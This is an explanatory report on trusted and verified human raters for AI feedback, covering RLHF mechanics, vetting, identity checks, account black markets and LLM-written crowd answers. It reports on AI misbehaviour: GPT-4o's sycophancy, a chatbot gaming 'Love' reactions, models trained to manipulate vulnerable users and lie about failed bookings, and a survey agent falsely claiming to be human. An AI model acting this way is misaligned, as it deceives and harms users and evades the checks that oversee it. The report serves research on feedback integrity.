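# Trusted and verified raters for feedback on AI outputs, and how well such schemes resist manipulation

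## How do people's judgements of AI outputs change a model?

AI developers use people's judgements of model outputs to help train and rank their models. A rater is anyone, paid or unpaid, who judges, flags or corrects an AI output (much of the literature says annotator or labeller). These judgements change how the models later behave, so anyone who can supply many of them, or a few that carry extra weight, has some influence over systems that hundreds of millions of people use. Schemes for trusted and verified raters are attempts to control that influence through rules about who may rate and whose ratings count for more.

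People's judgements change a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that raters prefer. A large language model first learns to continue text, and RLHF comes later, in a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, revised September 2026), describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Language models also now supply many of the judgements that people once made. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact balance between human and machine judgements in the latest models, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

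### From a rater's screen to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail the whole process by which people's judgements changed InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model and forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI, and chose them by a screening test. A contractor saw a prompt with four to nine answers and ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair becomes a preference label, a record that a rater judged one of two outputs better. The label contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reasons. The chosen answer may also be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

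The labels then train a reward model, whose job is to predict which outputs raters would prefer. OpenAI made one from a version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters by removing the last layer, so that the network puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those numbers to raters' choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

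$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters; adding five to both changes nothing.

If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater picks A. When a rater picks A, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.69, or 0.37. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, which widens the gap a little. If the rater had picked B, the penalty would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the algorithm would have narrowed the gap, with a push 2.2 times as strong. A false label therefore pushes the scores hardest when the reward model was both correct and highly confident.

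If 100 raters judge the same pair and 69 prefer A, the scores settle at a gap of 0.80, where the predicted share equals the observed one. If ten of those 69 reported the opposite of what they thought, the count would be 59 to 41 and the gap would shrink to 0.36. Twenty such raters would put B ahead. This arithmetic holds only for a single pair. A real reward model shares its parameters across tens of thousands of prompts, so a label's effect spreads to similar answers, where other labels can counteract it. Only experiments with deliberately false labels can measure how much a few of them change the model.

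In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, none with human labels. At this point the reward model stands in for the raters entirely. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model holds the process back, because the reward model is only a proxy and its scores stop being a good guide once the language model has moved too far. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the algorithm maximises the average of

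$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. At the exact optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the two answers began equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.5 (a value picked for illustration), the gap of 0.80 gives odds of about five to one. The trained model would produce A in 83% of the cases where it produces either, although only 69% of raters preferred A. With the ten false reports in the data the figure is 67%. So the procedure does more than copy the raters' split: it can enlarge a majority, and a small $\beta$ enlarges it more. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) summarises, exploits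 the same relation to train on the pairs without a separate reward model.

A fairly small amount of human feedback can change a model considerably. OpenAI trained InstructGPT using written examples for some 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers for some 33,000. Raters preferred the answers of the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, acknowledged that it learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

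Even in that small, instructed group, two raters gave the same label only 72.6% of the time. If honest raters differ on more than a quarter of comparisons, a single odd label is no evidence of bad faith, and a manipulator who lies only occasionally is hard to detect. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since raters can share a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

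### The other channels

Ranked comparisons from paid raters are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Paid comparisons also give the buyer more control than any other feedback channel, because the buyer writes the instructions and can usually trace a label to the worker who made it.

Raters can also write the answer they want. The InstructGPT contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI trained the model to reproduce them word by word before any ranking began. A comparison only ranks two existing answers, whereas a written answer or correction can put new content into the model. Lambert judges that text from stronger models has since largely replaced human writing for ordinary instructions, though not for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

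A safety flag records a rater's judgement of whether an output has a specific fault. The InstructGPT raters answered yes or no for each output on faults such as sexual content, harmful advice or denigration of a protected group, and OpenAI used the answers to evaluate the model. OpenAI had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required raters to guess too much about how somebody would use the text. Developers can also train on safety judgements directly. In the work described below, Meta trains a separate reward model on expert raters' labels of safety violations.

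Members of the public can also vote on AI outputs. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena uses the votes to rank whole models, also with the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer. These votes change a model only indirectly, when a developer uses the ranking to decide what to train or release, but that influence is enough to give someone a reason to rig them.

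Developers can collect judgements for free by letting chatbot users mark answers with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that rating an answer may bring the entire conversation into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may likewise train on conversations that users of its business products rate, keeps them for up to five years, and removes the link to user and customer IDs before using them. Removing the link protects privacy, but it presumably also makes it harder to later discount ratings from accounts with a poor record.

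Unlike a paid comparison, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company can still train a model on such ratings. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to a response, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The Meta team assembled a million examples, raised the share of loved responses to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave this score relative to the scores for helpfulness and safety.

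In a live test, with at least a million prompts for each version, the middle setting brought 9.7% more Love reactions than the version without the signal, and the strongest setting brought 28% more. The models' tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell as the weight on Love reactions rose, and under heavy optimisation the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned Love reactions but didn't help users. Han and colleagues also report that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. They left the adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward model to counteract them. Meta ran the experiment itself and measured success by the same reaction it trained for, but the comparison is well controlled, and it shows that a reaction users give to one message in a thousand can visibly change a large model.

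### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally gave the best-known demonstration on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

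OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, confirmed that the company trains its models with signals such as thumbs up and thumbs down, and conceded that in the GPT‑4o update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we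 saw".

OpenAI said that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the problem, as one cause among several. Its post-mortem gives neither the signal's weight nor a comparison with a model trained without it, such as the one Meta ran. The trouble may also have begun earlier, since *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates the first warning signs to March, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The episode does show that OpenAI released a model whose reward was based partly on ordinary users' thumbs ratings.

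Users' judgements also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. These results were good, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. It followed the user results and launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

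Many users liked the agreeable model, and some continued to. When OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) reported that the model's remaining devotees reacted angrily. It put them at 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people a day.

A small group like that can have a disproportionate effect on a model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use in users who would reward it, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to such manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from the context and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The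 simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. Still, none of the simulated users was trying to attack the model, and a check on its average behaviour would have missed the manipulation of the 2%.

### Bad raters and the defences against them

Some raters deliberately manipulate their feedback, and others just do poor work. A careless rater clicks through tasks without reading them, which adds noise and sometimes a consistent bias, such as favouring longer answers. A strategic rater reads carefully but misreports their judgements to influence the model or the ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that ordinary reward modelling can encourage this even among people with no malice, because it pools everyone's comparisons into a single score, and a rater whose tastes differ from the majority's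 may gain by misreporting them. A sybil attacker is one person or group operating many accounts that look like independent raters. Colluding raters are separate people who coordinate their judgements.

The operators of a rating scheme can defend it in four ways. They can select raters, either by accepting an open crowd with little or no test of skill or identity, or by admitting only people vetted through an exam, credentials or past work. They can verify that each account belongs to the person it claims to, and that this person has no other accounts. They can weight the judgements, often by a reputation score computed from each rater's record. And they can audit ratings as they come in, for instance by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks whose answers they already know.

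Each of these defences works against only some of the threats. Identity checks can stop a sybil attacker but do little about a careless rater whose identity has been verified. Gold questions catch careless raters, but a strategic rater can answer them correctly and lie elsewhere. As far as anyone has reported, the ChatGPT users of April 2025 were none of the four kinds of bad rater. They gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked, and identity checks would not have removed their ratings. OpenAI said it would change the weighting so that long-term satisfaction counted for more than immediate reactions.

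## How do laboratories and platforms select and verify raters?

A paid rater usually applies and states their credentials, proves their identity, takes a test, completes some trial tasks, and then works under audits that can lead to removal. Companies vary the order and skip some steps. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they had chosen raters for early models, and their approaches were almost opposite.

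### Two early approaches

OpenAI wanted raters for InstructGPT who would notice sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political text. Ouyang and colleagues assessed candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and were scored on how closely they agreed with the researchers' own labels and rankings. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used these answers to put together a team that covered a broad range of topics and groups.

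The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised records. Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters they chose later answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American.

Sensitivity and overall quality have no answer key, so a screening test like this measures how closely a candidate's judgement matches the researchers'. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, to see whether people who had not helped train InstructGPT would like its outputs as much as those who had. They did, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. OpenAI did not design this comparison to test the screening, but it provides no evidence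 that screening made raters more consistent.

Another of their experiments suggests that reward models mostly learned preferences shared across the whole team of raters, rather than those of a small clique. They split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

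Anthropic chose its raters largely by their writing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies, so they spot-checked the writing and did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. They started with US workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workers, whose work looked considerably worse in spot checks, though they made no systematic comparison.

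About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. The researchers evaluated only these workers, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, so in effect their first weeks of paid work served as the trial. Those who did well and people from Upwork formed a group of around 30 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks and talked to the researchers daily over Slack. The researchers banned a few others for very poor work. Using a small pool of people the researchers know personally makes it hard to use fake accounts, but it gives each member a lot of influence.

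Bai and colleagues later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected by chance. OpenAI had wanted around 75% agreement from its candidates, though on different material, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their own sample was unrepresentatively bad. Some of the labels were certainly poor, as crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

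Anthropic did not use the standard controls, gold questions and agreement scores, because they work best when many raters see the same fixed tasks. Its raters had a new conversation each time, and the models changed frequently. The researchers did try having crowdworkers review one another's conversations. Workers who often chose difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to tell which of two sophisticated replies was better. A strict cutoff on agreement would probably have removed some of the most valuable workers.

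The light screening was good enough for Anthropic's purpose. The reward model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because honest mistakes vary and partly cancel out over many labels. Coordinated raters could all make the same errors, which would not cancel out, so this result is little evidence of how well light screening would work against them. OpenAI's stricter test has a similar limit, since a strategic rater could have passed it.

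### Applications and credentials

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes early projects in which researchers sometimes tested their labellers and promoted those who performed well, for example by showing high agreement, to "super raters". Companies have since put more weight on professional background. GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, uses the same title for people it hires into a better-paid grade. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. They told her that the firm began with 25 super raters in 2023 and expanded to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. Many early recruits were teachers. Others were writers or had master's degrees in fine arts, and a few had doctorates in subjects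 such as physics. Super raters started at $21 an hour and generalists at $16.

A credential improves a label only if the firm gives the rater tasks that match it, and the workers said that GlobalLogic often did not. One super rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, about which he said he had "no knowledge". Another worker, a writer with less than a week's training, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Google's contractors could skip prompts outside their expertise until December 2024, when Google told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

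The mismatch dates back to at least 2023, when Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* described a Bloomberg investigation of raters at Appen and Accenture who worked on Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. In one training example, raters had to assess Bard's dosage advice for a blood-pressure drug. They sometimes had only three minutes for a task, and Google told them in its guidelines that they did not need to do "a rigorous fact check".

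Google disputes the importance of such ratings. It told Bansal that they are one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if so, the ratings could influence a model indirectly, as votes on Arena do. The workers' testimony is first-hand and fairly consistent, but it comes from ten people, most of them unhappy with the job, so it can't show how often thousands of raters judged subjects they did not understand.

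Vendors also have a commercial reason to stress their raters' expertise. Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, advertises "specialized human expertise". But *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides on survey methods, lists Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific under crowdworkers, who are fast and cheap but vary in quality and training. It lists doctors, lawyers and linguists separately, as experts who deliver high quality but are expensive and scarce. The slides include no measurements to support this classification, and a single company can supply both kinds of worker, so a buyer would need to know which kind had done a particular batch.

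### Identity checks

Most of the labelling firms whose procedures are public check identity in much the same way, and several use the same outside company, Persona. A contributor photographs an official document and takes a selfie, and Persona compares the two. According to Mindrift's *Let’s get real*, the check usually takes up to 20 minutes, and a contributor who passes can work on any project without repeating it. OneForma also uses a document and a selfie, but only for contributors it asks to verify, according to its *Identity Verification*.

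Handshake AI's written policies require more. According to its *Identity Verification* page, contributors must pass a Persona check before their first project. Under its *Identity verification and account authenticity* policy, the company may also confirm a person's qualifications and workplace, and may repeat the checks periodically. The policy bans forged documents and altered or synthetic images. Another annotation platform uses the same kind of check to help decide whether to restore a restricted account. According to its *Account Verification Guidelines*, contributors have 30 days to respond to an invitation to verify, and the check also protects their earnings, since only the account holder can withdraw them.

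Scale AI also relies on rules about accounts. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which also cover Scale AI's other platforms, forbid contributors from creating multiple accounts, sharing login details, or buying or selling accounts. Contributors must not misrepresent who or where they are, and may use a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, only when an administrator asks them to.

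All of this is the vendors' own description, and written rules don't show how often false applicants get through. A check at sign-up should make it harder for one person to open many accounts, because each needs a document and a matching face. It shows much less about who uses the account afterwards, so rented accounts are a problem even for firms that verify everyone. Periodic checks could help, but Handshake AI only reserves the right to make them, and Mindrift presents their absence as a convenience.

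### Tests and training

Scale AI's guidelines require contributors to complete any certification and qualification tests for a project. The guidelines do not specify a pass mark, and tests differ between projects, so admission to the platform does not guarantee any particular skill.

For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, journalists interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Contributors in Portugal, the United States, Argentina and Germany said their training and meetings were mostly unpaid. John, a British worker about to begin a doctorate in literature, spent about 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training over three months. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, that comes to about $11.25 for each hour he put in. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that turned out not to exist.

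Unpaid training has mixed effects on the quality of a rater pool. It makes extra accounts harder to run, since someone has to do the training for each one. But it also drives out honest people who can earn more elsewhere; John, for example, stopped taking tasks. A person who wanted to influence a model and didn't care about the wage would have less reason to leave.

### Audits and removal

GlobalLogic audits its raters by assigning the same case to more than one of them. If their ratings differ, the raters meet to reach consensus. One worker told Bansal that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told Bansal that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the result. Agreement reached in a meeting is not evidence that the raters independently made the same judgement, so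 a firm that wanted to measure quality by agreement would have to record the ratings from before the meeting.

Monitoring raters' speed can undermine checks on quality, because docking pay for slow work gives even conscientious raters a reason to be careless. One GlobalLogic rater said that her limit for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words or more. A supervisor told the writer who had handled the chemotherapy task to "just get the numbers done". On Outlier, an on-screen timer tracks the work, and contributors who run over may continue at a lower rate of pay. Two contributors on different continents confirmed to AlgorithmWatch that they were paid nothing for a task they did not finish in time.

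The last sanction is removal. Scale AI may take contributors off tasks or disable their accounts, and Handshake AI may also restrict payment, suspend people or deactivate them permanently. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that, after about three days of comparing answers from two AI models, they received an email alleging a policy breach and their account was suspended. The worker said they had earned around $20 to $30 but received no money, and got no proper response when they asked about the suspension. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was justified.

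Secrecy makes such cases hard to check. Scale AI forbids its contributors to discuss projects outside approved channels, and Outlier gives its clients code names, so most workers don't know whose model they are rating. The code names may make it harder for an outsider to target a particular laboratory's model. But the secrecy also means that independent evidence comes mostly from workers who break a confidentiality agreement, and aggrieved workers are probably more willing to do that.

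### What the laboratories disclose

Laboratories now publish much less about their raters than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it works with data platforms whose workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it chooses platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working conditions. These standards cover how platforms treat their workers and don't specify how platforms select them.

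Outside assessors at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models found little more. Their *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic zero on three indicators: its main sources of human-generated data, the instructions it gives them, and the pay, location and protection of the workers. Anthropic replied that the data came from its own teams and various outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. The assessors acknowledged that it had published substantial information on workers' wellbeing. They gave no credit for the instructions in its older research because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still uses the spot checks of 2022, so they are weak evidence of how it chooses raters today.

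More recent documentation is brief too. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the section on crowd workers is less than a page long.

### Users and trusted flaggers

Ordinary users can normally rate a chatbot's answers without passing any of these steps, though some have to prove their identity for other reasons. Anthropic asks certain Claude users for a photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, as part of its integrity and safety checks, and it too uses Persona. In *Identity verification*, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are. Taken literally, that would prevent it from using the check to give verified users' feedback more weight.

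A laboratory could instead let users earn more weight for their feedback, for instance by comparing their past flags with expert reviewers' verdicts. This would require a lasting record for each account. X, formerly Twitter, already applies this principle in its public Community Notes scheme, where contributors earn the right to write notes through their record of rating other people's notes.

Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 creates the legal status of "trusted flagger" for organisations that report illegal content to online platforms. Although the scheme is unrelated to AI training, it specifies conditions, privileges and penalties that labelling firms mostly decide for themselves.

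An organisation applies to the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, in the EU country where it is established. It must show that it has particular expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works diligently, accurately and objectively. Platforms must then give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay. The organisation must report publicly at least once a year on the notices it has submitted and what the platforms did about them.

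If a trusted flagger submits a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, the platform must pass the evidence to the regulator. If the regulator finds legitimate reasons to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. It can revoke the status if the organisation no longer meets the conditions, but must first give the organisation a chance to respond. The suspended Outlier worker did not mention having such a chance. Trusted flagger status gets a notice read sooner, but the platform still decides whether the content is illegal. A paid rater has more power in this respect, because a preference label can go into training without anyone reviewing it.

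## Does a verified account show who is doing the rating?

A verified account doesn't show who is doing the rating. Somebody else may have taken it over, or its owner may be passing the tasks to a language model. Either way, the ratings carry the credentials and reputation score of a person who did not make the judgements.

### The trade in accounts

Outlier and similar firms set pay by country, so an account registered in Europe or the United States earns far more than one registered in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that exploits the difference. Traders on Facebook and WhatsApp offer accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and other companies. Some buyers take over an account completely. Other account owners keep the account and hire a "tasker", usually in a poorer country, to do the work for a share of the pay.

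Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts. Facebook removed about 40 of them. Survey researchers had already seen accounts traded this way. The psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker IDs for MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

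AlgorithmWatch's reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, entered the market under two aliases. As "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number, they joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man called "Felix", who had a Kenyan number, was looking for somebody in Spain with a photo ID so he could open an Outlier account in that person's name. He took Bartolome's details and began the application. A text message arrived on the Spanish phone, and Outlier's system asked for the ID. The reporters stopped there, so they did not learn whether Outlier would have approved the account. Felix's plan relied on a genuine ID and a willing owner, which would be harder for an identity check to catch than a forged ID. He claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work every day, but the reporters had no other evidence of this.

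The reporters also tried to buy an account. "Rehan" offered one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. They sent the money, then another $30 that he demanded for an add-on. When he asked for $50 more, they refused, and he never delivered the account. His original price equals two hours' pay at the rate he claimed, but it is poor evidence of what a working verified account costs, because a swindler can quote any price.

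The reporters used their second alias, "Tudor" from Romania, to advertise for taskers, offering 40% of an account's earnings. A man in India offered to sell them access to an Indian Outlier account for $25. The other six people they spoke to were from Kenya, where Scale AI's platform Remotasks had operated on a large scale until March 2024. "Victor" showed them a Canadian account and said he had worked on it the week before for half its earnings. "Jonathan" sent images with dates, project names and an Italian internet address. These images are the investigation's best evidence that outsiders work on other people's accounts, but screenshots are easy to fake, and both men had a reason to exaggerate because they were looking for work.

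A third man, "Mugo", said he managed a team of taskers. He complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had detected them. He also claimed to be a project leader at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch thought unlikely because the company had left Kenya, so his figure may be unreliable too. If it is right, one man controlled 40 accounts despite the checks at sign-up, and Outlier's later monitoring found them. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had begun banning many more people and investigating the Facebook groups.

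AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly and gave no figures. Its spokesperson said every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work, and that the company also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection" and deactivates accounts where necessary.

The taskers in this investigation wanted wages, and none showed any interest in changing a model. Some may even be good raters. Jonathan described himself as a specialist in mathematical problems, and Victor thought accounts usually got suspended for poor work. A skilled substitute would pass gold questions, so the client would not notice the swap. The same market could also supply a sybil attacker with verified accounts.

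### The "Bulba Experts" programme

Scale AI had a different problem on "Bulba Experts", a programme that was supposed to provide Google with experts in the relevant fields, often with advanced degrees. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Sam Blum's 2025 investigation for the magazine Inc., which used Scale AI's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

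A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever" and that nobody verified that workers had the degrees clients had asked for. The manager recalled that the department that assigned workers once put 800 spammers on the team, and they spammed all of the tasks. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because Scale AI could not catch them all, and that some of those it did catch came back.

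Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to recognise text from ChatGPT. In memos and guidelines, it also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans also shut out honest people in those countries and give them a reason to look for an account registered elsewhere.

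Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Scale AI, replied that the story was full of inaccuracies. In a statement that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) reproduces, he said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This is partly compatible with the contractors' account, since Scale AI could have paid for spam and then removed it before delivery. The important question is how much spam its filters missed, and Inc. left open whether Google ever received contaminated data. The former staff say that there were too few people to track the spammers down, so it seems unlikely that the filters caught everything. That doesn't show that the spam changed Gemini.

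Better identity checks could have stopped banned contributors from returning under another name, but they would not have revealed that a contributor lacked the required degree or that ChatGPT had written the answer.

### Raters who let a language model answer

Researchers noticed the second of these problems soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a later study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, said they used such models for open-ended questions.

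Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed answers written by a model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Many of them had used crowds to collect data for work on AI models, 58% to evaluate model outputs and 38% to train models.

These are percentages of researchers, so they don't show what share of the answers came from a model. The researchers mostly relied on an "AI-like" style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. Both signs are fallible. A person may write blandly, and a carefully prompted model can write like a person. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

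Verifying people's identity does little to prevent them from using an LLM to write their answers. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had an innocent reason, such as using a translator, but an ID check can't distinguish them from participants who used an LLM to answer.

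A model can also do the entire task. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built a program that completes surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which resemble gold questions. Westwood also told it to type one number if it was human and another if it was a language model. The program gave the human answer every time, and so did seven of nine other models.

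Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Westwood drew. They distinguish a person who gets help from a model, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates on a platform under its own identity without human involvement. Westwood tested an agent on surveys, but did not test whether it could build a credible account history while the platform compared its behaviour across many studies. He also withheld his code, so others cannot repeat the test. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

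Their distinction is useful whatever their interests, because an autonomous agent has to get past the identity check, while a verified rater who consults a chatbot has already passed it honestly.

### Which checks still catch it?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best measurements so far. They built 12 detection tests into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to participants on seven online platforms. They included the in-person group to measure how often real people fail each test, because otherwise a difficult test would make a platform seem full of AI agents.

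Five of the 12 tests worked, meaning that fewer than 2% of the people but more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents failed them. The most effective one flagged answers with an unnaturally fast or even typing rhythm, too few keystrokes or suspicious pasting. It caught every ordinary agent and flagged none of the people. Two others contained hidden instructions that software reads but people don't see. Another was a "reverse shibboleth", a question that a machine can answer but a person normally can't. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, a tool for detecting automated visitors to websites.

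The other seven tests did not separate people from agents, because on each one either both groups nearly always passed or more than 16% of the people failed. These seven included ordinary attention checks and tests that relied on respondents admitting to using AI. Gold questions probably have the same weakness when a capable model answers them.

Zhang and colleagues then counted everyone who failed at least one of the five effective tests:

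| Group | Participants | Failed at least one test |
|---|---:|---:|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
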